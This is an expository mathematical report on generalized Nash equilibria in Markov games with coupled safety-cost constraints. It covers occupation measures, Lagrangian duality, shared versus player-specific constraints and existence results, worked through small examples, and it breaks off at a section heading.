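# Generalized Nash equilibria in Markov games with coupled safety constraints

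## Markov games, safety costs and budgets

A Markov game models several agents acting over time in a shared environment, each trying to maximise its own reward. In many applications the agents must also keep some measure of harm below a limit, and that harm depends on all their actions. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, give the example of cars at an intersection, where one car's move may or may not cause a collision, depending on what the other cars do. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) adds buildings that control their own energy use but share grid capacity, and vehicles that plan their own routes but share chargers.

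A generalized Nash equilibrium is a joint plan that respects the limit and in which no agent can do better by changing only its own part while still respecting the limit. The concept combines two older ones, the equilibrium of a game and the optimum of a constrained decision problem.

### Acting over time

In the model Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) describe, the game is in one of finitely many states at each stage, and each agent picks an action from a finite set. The state and the joint action, which is the list of everyone's actions, determine each agent's reward and the transition probabilities, which are the chances of each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games as "stochastic games" and proved that an equilibrium exists when there are two players and one's gain is the other's loss. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*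 recounts that Fink later extended the result to many players with arbitrary rewards.

In an example made up for this report, two vehicles arrive together at an unmarked junction. The state records which vehicles are still waiting: both, only vehicle 1, only vehicle 2, or neither. A waiting vehicle can wait or go. Going takes it across and earns a reward of 1, while waiting earns nothing. If both go at once, both get across but have a near miss.

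A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy gives action probabilities that depend only on the current state, so vehicle 1 might go with probability 0.3 whenever both vehicles are waiting, no matter how long they have waited. A product policy is a joint policy in which each agent randomises independently, as when two vehicles each toss their own coin. If a traffic light lets each vehicle go half the time, their joint policy is not a product policy, because one vehicle goes exactly when the other waits, and separate coin tosses cannot produce that correlation.

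To compare policies, each agent adds up its rewards. Write $\pi$ for the joint policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and joint action at time $t$, and $r_i$ for agent $i$'s reward. The discounted value is

$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The finite-horizon value instead sums the rewards over a fixed number of steps $H$, and policies may then depend on the step as well as the state. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, let the game stop at random after each step, which has much the same effect as discounting. Little in what follows turns on the choice.

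A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, with $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$,

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a vehicle at the junction collects 1 if it goes immediately and at most 0.9 if it waits. Going immediately is therefore best whatever the other vehicle does, so in equilibrium both go immediately and have a near miss every time.

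### A cost and a budget

Writing down a limit on near misses is often easier than choosing a penalty for them to subtract from the reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that choosing the penalty can be as hard as solving the original problem, since no simple relation links its size to the resulting behaviour. The model therefore gets a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a budget $b$ that the expected total cost must not exceed. At the junction, the cost is 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise, discounted like the reward, and the budget is 0.1. The budget limits only the average, and some individual runs will still end in a near miss.

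With only one agent, the game becomes a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises expected reward subject to budgets on expected costs. This problem matters for games because each agent faces one when the other agents' policies are fixed. Neyman notes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that when all the other players use fixed stationary strategies, the remaining player's problem is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process, which has no budgets. Jordan and colleagues make the corresponding observation for games with a cost, where fixing the other agents' policies leaves the remaining agent with a CMDP.

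Suppose, then, that vehicle 2 goes with probability 1/2 at every step while both are waiting. What should vehicle 1 do?

Working directly with action probabilities is awkward, because value is in general a nonconvex function of them: a search that improves the policy little by little can get stuck. The standard way round is to describe a policy by how often it does things. The occupation measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it visits each state and action pair,

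$$\rho(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Many authors multiply this by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries sum to one. Expected reward is now simply $\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, and expected cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are linear in $\rho$. With $\mu$ for the distribution of the starting state and $P$ for the transition probabilities, the CMDP becomes a linear program, the kind of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

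$$\max_{\rho \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a} \rho(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le b.$$

The equality is a conservation law, since every visit to a state comes either from starting there or from a transition out of a previous state and action. Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph on CMDPs is the usual reference for this program.

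A solution $\rho$ is a table of frequencies, and the agent needs a policy. Normalising recovers one:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches the state, and any choice of action will do there, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that normalising the occupation measure of any policy, even one that remembers the whole history, gives a stationary policy with the same occupation measure. This is because the original policy's frequencies satisfy the conservation law for the new policy, and that law has only one solution. The two policies therefore have the same reward and cost, so an agent in a CMDP loses nothing by restricting itself to stationary policies. In the finite-horizon case, the frequencies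 are indexed by step and the agent normalises them at each step, as in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

In the junction example, let $x_{go}$ and $x_{wait}$ be the expected discounted numbers of times that vehicle 1 goes and waits while both vehicles are there. After a wait, vehicle 2 stays with probability 1/2, so the conservation law is $x_{go} + x_{wait} = 1 + 0.45\, x_{wait}$. Going causes a near miss half the time, so the budget constraint is $0.5\, x_{go} \le 0.1$. The reward is $x_{go} + 0.45\, x_{wait}$, because with probability 1/2 a wait lets vehicle 1 cross alone one step later. Under the conservation law, the reward increases with $x_{go}$, so vehicle 1 raises $x_{go}$ to its limit of 0.2, which gives $x_{wait} \approx 1.455$. Vehicle 1 therefore goes with probability $0.2/1.655$, about 0.12, and its value is about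 0.855.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Neyman gives David Blackwell's classical result that, without a budget, a finite Markov decision process with a fixed discount factor has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. Adding a budget can make randomising necessary and can make the optimal policy depend on the starting state.

When both vehicles are waiting, vehicle 1 has two deterministic options. It collects about 0.818 if it always waits, but if it always goes, its expected cost is 0.5, five times the budget. The optimal policy randomises between the two and collects 0.855, which no deterministic policy can achieve within the budget. A linear program always attains its best value at some corner of the feasible region. Without a budget, every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, but the budget cuts through the region and creates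 new corners, which can correspond to randomised policies.

Under constraints, the optimal policy can also depend on the distribution of starting states. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the agent begins on the left with probability $\beta$ and the constraint discourages moving right. For $\beta$ above 1/2, the only optimal stationary policy stays left with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$.

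*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one would. At the junction there is one constraint, and vehicle 1 uses one extra action. A designer may still want a deterministic policy, since customers and regulators tend to dislike randomised decisions. However, the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one, and even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

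### A price on cost

Penalties come back at this point in a more disciplined form. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is a price per unit of cost, and the Lagrangian is the agent's reward after it has paid for any cost above the budget and received credit for any budget left unused:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(V_c(\pi) - b\bigr).$$

Here $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the expected total reward and cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $r - \lambda c$ and no constraint. Let $d(\lambda)$ be the best value it can achieve for that $\lambda$. The $\lambda$ term never lowers the value of a policy within the budget, so $d(\lambda)$ is at least as large as the constrained optimum for every $\lambda$. Minimizing $d(\lambda)$ over $\lambda$ gives the tightest such bound. The difference between this bound and the constrained optimum is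 the duality gap, and strong duality means that the gap is zero.

For a single agent, the duality gap is zero under mild conditions. Paternain and colleagues prove this for bounded rewards when Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had earlier shown that, under suitable conditions, there is no gap for models with countably many states.

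The proof by Paternain and colleagues relies on occupation measures. The set of occupation measures is convex, so averaging those of the best policy for a tight budget and the best policy for a loose one gives the occupation measure of some third policy. Reward and cost are linear in the occupation measure, so this policy earns the average reward at the average cost. The optimal reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, meaning that each further unit of budget adds no more reward than the last. A concave curve has a straight line touching it from above at the actual budget, and the slope of that line is the Lagrange multiplier that closes the duality gap. The argument needs a single, fixed set of transition probabilities. When the agent must guard against the worst case over a range of them, a gap can open, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained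 Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap disappears once the range shrinks to a point.

At the junction, the optimal multiplier is $\lambda = 4/11$, about 0.364. With this penalty, going earns $1 - 0.5 \times 4/11 = 9/11$ on average, the same as always waiting. Adding the budget term $\lambda b$ gives 0.855, which equals the constrained optimum, so there is no duality gap. But because vehicle 1 is indifferent between going and waiting at this multiplier, "always go" scores as well as the correct policy even though it uses five times the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* warns about this problem. The optimal multiplier gives the optimal value, but the agent must still check the budget to find an optimal policy.

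### The two-action example

A smaller game will serve for most of the later calculations. Alatur and colleagues constructed it to show that strong duality can fail once there are several agents. It has one state and two agents, each with actions 1 and 2. Both receive the same reward, given by matrix $A$, and the cost is in matrix $B$. Rows are the first agent's action and columns the second's:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \tfrac12.$$

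Both agents choosing action 2 earns them the most and is the only pair of actions with a cost. The budget allows this pair at most half the time.

Let $p$ be the probability that the first agent chooses action 2, and $q$ the same for the second. Under a product policy they randomise independently, so the expected reward is

$$3(1-p)(1-q) + 2(1-p)q + 2p(1-q) + 4pq = 3 - p - q + 3pq,$$

and the expected cost is $pq$ (author's calculation). The constraint is therefore $pq \le 1/2$.

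Whether an agent is within the budget depends on both agents' probabilities. If the first agent keeps $p$ at 1/2 or below, the second may choose any $q$. If the first chooses $p = 1$, the second must keep $q$ at 1/2 or below. Similarly, at the junction, vehicle 1 may use any policy when vehicle 2 goes with probability 0.1 at each step, but may go with probability at most 0.12 when vehicle 2 goes with probability 1/2. In an ordinary game, one agent's choice of policy changes the returns of the other agents' policies. When the cost depends on the joint action, that choice also changes which policies the other agents are allowed to use.

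## What a generalized Nash equilibrium is when constraints are coupled

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by switching to any other policy it has. When a budget depends on every agent's policy, the others' policies rule out some of those alternatives, so in a generalized Nash equilibrium (GNE), no agent can do better by switching to a policy that is still allowed.

### The definition

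Suppose the game has costs $c_1, \dots, c_k$ with budgets $b_1, \dots, b_k$, and let $J_i$ list the constraints that agent $i$ must respect. Write $V_{c_j}(\pi)$ for the expected total of cost $c_j$ under the joint product policy $\pi$. The feasible reply set of agent $i$, given the others' policies, is

$$F_i(\pi_{-i}) = \{\pi_i : V_{c_j}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le b_j \ \text{ for every } j \in J_i\}.$$

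A joint policy is feasible if each agent's policy lies in that agent's feasible reply set. A GNE is a feasible joint policy $\pi$ with

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \pi_i' \in F_i(\pi_{-i}).$$

This definition differs from the ordinary one only in the range of $\pi_i'$. The constraints here limit expected totals over the whole game. A stricter kind of constraint must hold in every state the agents visit and needs separate treatment.

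At the junction, when vehicle 2 went with probability 1/2, vehicle 1's best reply was to go with probability about 0.12. If both vehicles must respect the near-miss budget, this pair of policies is a GNE (author's calculation). Vehicle 2 would do better by going sooner, but the pair already uses the whole budget, so going more often would exceed it.

In a GNE in stationary policies, each agent's policy solves the CMDP that results from fixing the other agents' policies. Checking stationary deviations is enough, because an agent in a CMDP gains nothing by remembering the history.

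Algorithms usually stop near an equilibrium rather than exactly at one, so Alatur and colleagues also define an approximate version. An $\varepsilon$-GNE is a feasible joint policy from which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy within its feasible reply set. The tolerance applies only to rewards. In the two-action example, suppose both agents choose action 2 with probability 0.7. The expected cost is 0.49, and either agent could still raise its probability to about 0.714 for a gain of about 0.016, so the pair is an $\varepsilon$-GNE for $\varepsilon = 0.016$. If both choose action 2 with probability 0.72, the cost is about 0.518, which violates the constraint, so the pair is not an $\varepsilon$-GNE for any $\varepsilon$ (author's calculation).

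### Where the concept comes from

The idea is nearly as old as Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950 and 1951. In *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952), Gerard Debreu described social systems in which the actions of all the other agents determine which actions an agent may choose. He proved that an equilibrium exists under conditions that include every agent always having a feasible reply. According to the survey *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007), Debreu meant the paper as mathematical preparation for a larger result about markets.

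Two years later, Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that an economy with production, exchange and consumption has an equilibrium by turning it into what they called an abstract economy. Its players are the producers, the consumers and a fictitious player who sets prices. A consumer can buy only what its initial holdings and its share of company profits will pay for, so the set of affordable purchases changes when the price-setter changes a price or a producer changes its plans. Other players can therefore make a purchase unaffordable, whereas in an ordinary game they can only make it less attractive.

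In 1965, J. B. Rosen gave the concept a different form, in which every player must keep the joint strategy inside a single permitted set. He proved that an equilibrium exists when that set is convex and each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) describes Rosen's constraints as shared and Debreu's as non-shared, since Debreu let each player face its own.

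Constrained Markov games have a separate origin. Alatur and colleagues credit them to Altman and Shwartz, who combined stochastic games with the theory of CMDPs in 2000. In their model, all agents jointly control one Markov chain and observe its state and the past actions. Recent definitions stay close to Debreu's. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes games in which the feasibility of one agent's strategy depends on the joint strategies of the others.

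The generalized Nash equilibrium problem has many names because economists, engineers and mathematicians often worked on it without knowing of each other's results. Facchinei and Kanzow list "social equilibrium problem", "coupled constraint equilibrium problem", "abstract economy" and "pseudo-game", among others. The feasible reply set is also called the "feasible response set", and *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) calls the rule that assigns it a "constraint correspondence".

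### Who has to respect the constraint

The definition does not specify which constraints go on each agent's list $J_i$. That choice changes the equilibria, even when the rewards, costs and budgets stay the same.

In the two-action example, the agents choose action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and their common reward is $3 - p - q + 3pq$. Raising $p$ changes this reward at the rate $3q - 1$. So each agent does best by choosing action 2 as often as the constraint allows when the other chooses it more than a third of the time, and by never choosing it when the other chooses it less than a third of the time.

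The constraints become uncoupled if we replace the original cost with a separate cost for each agent's own use of action 2, and let each agent use that action at most half the time. The second agent must then keep $q \le 1/2$ whatever the first does. Neither agent's feasible set depends on the other's policy, so a GNE is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to feasible policies. Uncoupled constraints are less common in Markov games than they appear, because even if an agent's cost depends only on its own action and the current state, the other agents may influence which states occur and therefore the agent's expected total cost.

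*Player-specific constraints.* With the original cost restored, suppose that only the first agent must keep $pq \le 1/2$, while the second may choose any $q$. For example, two delivery fleets might both cause collisions when only one has an insurance contract that caps its collisions. That fleet alone would lose its cover if the cap were exceeded.

*Shared constraints.* Finally, make both agents respect $pq \le 1/2$, as a traffic law would. This is the version that Alatur and colleagues use.

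The equilibria are as follows (author's calculation):

| Constraint | Replies open to the second agent | Equilibria $(p, q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | $q \le 1/2$ | $(0,0)$, $(1/3,1/3)$, $(1/2,1/2)$ |
| Player-specific (first agent only) | any $q$ | $(0,0)$, $(1/3,1/3)$, $(1/2,1)$ |
| Shared | any $q$ with $pq \le 1/2$ | $(0,0)$, $(1/3,1/3)$, every pair with $pq = 1/2$ |

If both agents choose action 2 with probability $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.707, they use the whole budget. When the constraint is shared, neither agent may raise its probability, and this pair of strategies is a GNE. When the constraint applies only to the first agent, the second can raise its probability to 1 and gain about 0.33. This raises the expected cost to 0.707, which violates the first agent's constraint but not any constraint on the second. The deviation is therefore allowed, and the pair is not a GNE.

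In the table, every equilibrium of the player-specific game is also an equilibrium of the shared one. *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint* (Braouezec and Kiani, 2021) proves that this holds in general. Braouezec and Kiani start from a game in which each agent has an individual constraint, then require every agent to satisfy everyone's constraints. An equilibrium of the first game satisfies all the constraints, so it is still feasible in the second. It is also still an equilibrium, because no agent gains any new deviations. The added restrictions may also rule out every profitable deviation from some other joint policy, which then becomes an equilibrium. Braouezec and Kiani give a pollution problem and a public-good problem in which an equilibrium may exist only after the agents agree to share their constraints.

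The Markov game literature uses both player-specific and shared constraints, often under the same name. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021) gives each of two players its own constraint on a discounted total that depends on both players' policies. (ARAT stands for additive rewards and additive transitions, meaning that each player contributes a separate term to the rewards and to the transitions.) A theorem about equilibria under player-specific constraints does not necessarily describe all the equilibria under shared ones. The two definitions coincide when all players have the same constraints.

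### Agents coupled only through costs

*Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2008) studies a special case in which the coupling is easier to see. Each agent has its own state, which only that agent's actions affect, and it sees only its own past states and actions. The agents affect one another only through costs, which depend on everyone's states and actions. The paper uses long-run averages instead of discounted totals.

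Their illustration is a set of mobile phones transmitting to one base station. Each phone has a private state, the quality of its radio channel, and chooses how strongly to transmit and where to point its antenna. Each phone's objective is to send as much information as possible, but its signal interferes with the others. The limit on each phone's average transmission power is uncoupled, so the phones interact through their objectives, though the model also allows constraints that depend on all players.

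To find one agent's best reply, Altman and colleagues average its cost over what the others do in the long run. Let $f_l(x_l, a_l)$ be the long-run frequency with which agent $l$ is in state $x_l$ and takes action $a_l$. Agent $i$ then faces the cost

$$\bar c_i(x_i, a_i) = \sum_{x_{-i},\, a_{-i}} \Bigl(\prod_{l \ne i} f_l(x_l, a_l)\Bigr)\, c_i(x, a),$$

and its best reply solves a linear program of the kind used for CMDPs. The frequencies multiply because the state processes are independent. When another agent changes its policy, $\bar c_i$ changes, and with it the budget constraint $\sum f_i(x_i,a_i)\, \bar c_i(x_i,a_i) \le b_i$. The conservation law that links agent $i$'s visits to its own states stays the same. In a general Markov game the others also influence the transitions, so both parts of the linear program move.

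Each player in this model has its own constraints. A deviation is allowed if it satisfies the deviating player's constraints, even if it violates those of other players. Altman and colleagues note that this is why their definition differs from Rosen's.

### Penalties, best policies and leaders

A GNE differs from an equilibrium of a game in which agents are penalised for violations. Subtracting a penalty from the rewards gives an ordinary game, in which an agent may exceed the budget if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. In the two-action example, suppose both agents incur a penalty of 1 per unit of cost. If both choose action 2, each earns $4 - 1 = 3$, and an agent that switches alone gets 2. Both choosing action 2 is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game, although its cost is twice the budget. Alatur and colleagues use the same penalty to show that a penalty method can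 return an unsafe policy. Both choosing action 2 remains an equilibrium for penalties up to 2 per unit. Above 2, the only equilibrium is for both to choose action 1, so no GNE that uses the budget is an equilibrium of the penalised game (author's calculation).

A GNE also does not have to be the best policy the agents could follow within the budget. In the same example, Alatur and colleagues find that the best feasible product policy has both agents choosing action 2 with probability $1/\sqrt2$, for a reward of about 3.09. It is also a GNE for both agents to always choose action 1, which earns 3. If one agent alone switches to action 2, its reward falls to 2. The agents would have to change their policies together to do better, but the definition considers only changes by one agent at a time.

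When all agents have the same reward and share every constraint, the best feasible policy is a GNE, because any feasible deviation leads to another feasible joint policy, which cannot earn more. Both conditions matter. If only the first agent is responsible for the cost, the best feasible policy in the two-action example is not an equilibrium, because the second agent can gain 0.33 by deviating. If the agents have different rewards, there may be no single policy that is best for all of them.

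The third neighbour is the leader-follower solution, or Stackelberg equilibrium. A leader commits to a choice, and a follower sees it and responds. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) gives an example in which the leader chooses $x$ and the follower $y$, both between −1 and 1, subject to $x + y \le 0$. The leader-follower solution is $x = 1/2$, $y = -1/2$. One payoff that produces it is $x^2 + y$, which the leader minimises and the follower maximises (author's calculation). The follower picks the largest permitted $y$, which is $-x$, so the leader minimises $x^2 - x$ and chooses $x = 1/2$.

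This solution is not a GNE. With $y$ held at −1/2, the leader would do better by moving to $x = 0$. It stays at 1/2 only because a larger $x$ forces the follower to accept a smaller $y$. In a GNE the leader cannot use the constraint to influence the follower, because each agent takes the others' policies as given. With the payoff $x^2 + y$, the leader-follower solution has the value −1/4, while every GNE has a value of at least 0, which is worse for the leader.

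### Can anyone play such a game?

An old objection to the concept also involves the order of moves. In an influential 1983 book, the economist Tatsuro Ichiishi argued that an abstract economy is not a game, because each player must know the others' strategies to know which of its own are feasible. He called it a "pseudo-game", useful only as a tool for proving existence theorems. Lequyer and Cojocaru (2021), in *The Replicator Dynamics of Generalized Nash Games*, illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors that forbids ties, a rule that two players cannot knowingly obey when they show their hands at the same time.

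The same thing can happen in the two-action example with a shared constraint. In one GNE, the first agent always chooses action 2 and the second chooses it half the time. In another, the roles are swapped. If each agent expects the equilibrium in which it always chooses action 2, both always choose it, and the expected cost is 1, which exceeds the budget of 1/2. In an ordinary game, agents that expect different equilibria may get poor rewards. Here they also break the safety limit, even though each agent's choice would have satisfied it if the other had acted as expected.

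The objection no longer applies when one agent moves first and only the follower's options depend on the other agent's choice. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* notes that this arrangement is a genuine game, since the follower knows its options when it chooses. But as the previous example showed, its solutions need not be GNEs. Using GNEs for agents that move simultaneously still requires another explanation of how the constraint comes to be satisfied.

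A GNE can be seen as the point where agents stop adjusting their policies. Suppose two agents each choose action 2 half the time, at an expected cost of 1/4. Each would prefer to choose it always, and the constraint allows either one to do so if the other doesn't change. If the first agent switches alone, the second can choose action 2 at most half the time, which it already does, so the process stops at a GNE. If both switch together, they exceed the budget (author's calculation). This interpretation therefore works if the agents can observe each other's current policies, take turns, and check the constraint before each move.

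Lequyer and Cojocaru use a projection to prevent violations. Each player drifts towards better payoffs, and the projection removes any part of the motion that would carry the joint strategy out of the feasible set. For shared constraints with a convex feasible set, the points where this motion stops are GNEs. Because the projection acts on the joint strategy, computing it requires knowing every player's strategy. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* has agents simulate trajectories, estimate how far they exceed their limits and adjust penalties until they approach a feasible equilibrium. The agents can keep their violations inside the simulator, provided that it is accurate and that they wait for the process to finish before acting in the real environment.

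A second account treats the GNE as an agreement. The agents talk beforehand, settle on a joint policy and then act at the same time, each knowing what the others have promised. This removes the confusion over which equilibrium to play. The agreement is self-enforcing only against deviations within the feasible reply sets. If both agents have agreed to choose action 2 with probability 0.707, either could gain about 0.33 by always choosing it, and only the constraint rules this out. The agreement to choose action 1 would hold even without the constraint. Braouezec and Kiani accordingly speak of binding agreements, and they assume a form of cooperation that their model does not describe. An agreement that uses the whole budget requires either that each agent regard the limit as inviolable or that something like a contract make breaking it unattractive.

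The remaining possibility is an outside enforcer. *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems* (Bongarti and Hintermüller, 2025) gives the example of a regulator that requires the joint strategy to stay within a certain set. An enforcer that blocks infeasible choices must also decide whose choice to change, and its rule affects the game. Suppose both agents in the two-action example ask to always choose action 2, and the enforcer cuts back only the second agent, to 1/2. The first agent would do better to ask for 0.707, because the enforcer would then allow the second agent 0.707 as well, and the reward would rise from 3 to 3.09 (author's calculation). This makes the first agent a leader, since its request determines what the second is allowed. In a GNE, each agent takes the others' policies as given, so to obtain one the enforcer must reject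 an agent's infeasible deviation without adjusting anyone else's policy in response.

In some engineering applications, the enforcer makes all the choices. Facchinei and Kanzow describe telephone wires that carry broadband and interfere with one another. Each wire is modelled as a player that minimises its transmission power while keeping its data rate above a minimum, and that rate depends on the power in the other wires. A single decision maker computes the GNE and sets every wire's power accordingly. Ichiishi's objection does not arise because no player chooses its own move and so none can make an infeasible one.

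Enforcing a shared constraint on independent agents is harder in a Markov game than in rock-paper-scissors, where anyone can see a tie. The budget limits only an average, so a single near miss does not establish a violation, and an enforcer must either inspect the agents' policies or average over many runs. The agents may find it just as hard to check their own compliance. In the model of Altman and colleagues, they do not observe even their own costs, so an agent whose constraint depends on the others must know their policies to tell whether it is within its limit.

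## When an equilibrium exists

A finite Markov game without constraints always has an equilibrium in stationary policies. A game with coupled constraints may have none, even when it has a single state and its payoffs and constraints are linear.

### A game with no equilibrium

Jordan and Kamgarpour give an example in which two agents each choose a level of precaution, $x_1$ and $x_2$, between 0 and 1. Precaution is a burden, so each agent wants its own level to be as low as possible. Agent 1's only constraint is $x_2 \ge 1/2$, and agent 2's is $x_1 \ge 1/2$, so each agent's constraint depends only on the other's precaution. The agents could be the owners of two neighbouring warehouses, each with fire insurance that is valid only if the other owner takes enough precaution.

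A pair of choices is feasible only if both precaution levels are at least 1/2. Each agent's constraint depends only on the other agent's precaution, so at any feasible pair, agent 1 can gain by lowering its precaution to 0 and still satisfy its own constraint. This violates agent 2's constraint, but agent 1 is not required to prevent that. No feasible pair is therefore a GNE. If both agents drop to 0, both constraints fail, and neither agent can restore its own.

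This is also a constrained Markov game with one state. Let $x_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ takes a precaution that lowers its reward by 1. Each agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever the other does not take the precaution, and has a budget of 1/2 (author's calculation).

Suppose that both agents must respect both constraints. If $x_2$ is at least 1/2, agent 1 may choose any level from 1/2 upwards, and its best choice is 1/2. The same holds for agent 2, so $(1/2, 1/2)$ is a GNE. Sharing the constraints leaves the payoffs and the feasible pairs unchanged and only removes the deviation in which one agent saves effort by violating the other's constraint. The pollution problem of Braouezec and Kiani has the same remedy.

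### The strong Slater condition

In the precaution game with separate constraints, one agent can leave the other with no feasible reply at all. The theorem that Altman and Shwartz proved in 2000 excludes such cases by assuming the strong Slater condition: whatever the others do, each agent has a reply that satisfies its constraints with room to spare. In symbols, for every agent $i$ and all stationary policies $\pi_{-i}$ of the others, there is a policy $\pi_i$ with

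$$V_{c_j}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) < b_j \quad \text{for every } j \in J_i.$$

*A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (Singh and Hemachandra, 2012) states that a game with finitely many agents, states and actions and with discounted rewards and costs has a stationary GNE whenever this condition holds. The theorem allows each agent its own constraints. It also covers shared constraints, since a shared constraint is one that appears on every agent's list.

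The condition is easy to check when every agent has a harmless action. In the two-action example, an agent that never chooses action 2 keeps the expected cost at 0, below the budget of 1/2, whatever the other agent does. At the junction, a vehicle that always waits has no near misses. The condition fails when one agent alone can use up the whole budget, because the others then cannot bring the total below it.

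In a finite game, the condition also gives a single margin $\delta > 0$ that holds for every policy of the other agents. The smallest cost an agent can achieve varies continuously with the others' policies, and those policies form a closed and bounded set, so the slack in the constraint has a positive minimum.

### From best replies to an equilibrium

Proofs for unconstrained games usually work one state at a time. They assign a value to each possible next state, which turns the choice in the current state into an ordinary one-shot game, and then look for values that are consistent with one another. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023) note in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* that this method does not work in general for constrained games. A budget applies to the whole game, so the risk an agent may take in one state depends on how much it takes in the others.

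Altman and Shwartz therefore worked with occupation measures. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* outlines their argument, and the details below are this report's reconstruction.

Fix the stationary policies of everyone except agent $i$. Averaging over the others' actions gives the transition probabilities that agent $i$ faces,

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Bigl(\prod_{l \ne i} \pi_l(a_l \mid s)\Bigr)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

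and the same averaging gives its reward and costs. Agent $i$ now has a CMDP, and its best replies are the solutions of the linear program from the first section, with a table of frequencies $\rho_i(s, a_i)$ as the unknown.

The solutions of a linear program form a convex set, so the average of two optimal tables is also optimal. Optimal policies may not have this property when they are described by action probabilities. Suppose a single vehicle turns onto an icy road with probability $x$ and, once there, speeds with probability $y$. If speeding on the ice costs 1, the expected cost is $xy$. The policies $(x, y) = (1, 1/2)$ and $(1/2, 1)$ both meet a budget of 1/2, but their average, $(3/4, 3/4)$, has an expected cost of 9/16, which is over the budget. If the vehicle earns the same reward whatever it does, all policies within the budget are optimal, so the set of optimal policies is not convex.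 In the table of frequencies, $xy$ is a single entry, the frequency of speeding on the ice, and the budget is an upper limit on that entry (author's calculation).

Given a list of tables, one for each agent, we normalise each table to get a policy. The other agents' policies determine a linear program for each agent, and we collect all the lists made up of optimal tables for these programs. This maps each list of tables to a set of lists. If a list belongs to its own set, then each agent's table is optimal against the policies obtained from the other tables, and normalising it gives a policy with exactly the frequencies in the table. Each agent's policy is therefore a best feasible reply to the others, so the policies form a GNE.

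Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that such a list exists. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns each point of a closed, bounded and convex set a nonempty convex subset of that set. If the rule has a closed graph, some point belongs to its own subset. A closed graph means that if a sequence of points converges to x, and a sequence of points chosen from their assigned subsets converges to y, then y belongs to the subset assigned to x. Here, that means limits of best replies must themselves be best replies.

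The two-action example has one state, so a table of frequencies is a rescaled list of action probabilities. The first agent's best reply to $q = 0.8$ is 0.625, the largest permitted value. The second agent's best reply to 0.625 is 0.8, so the pair (0.625, 0.8) is one of the fixed points (author's calculation). Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but does not determine how many there are.

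### What the room to spare is for

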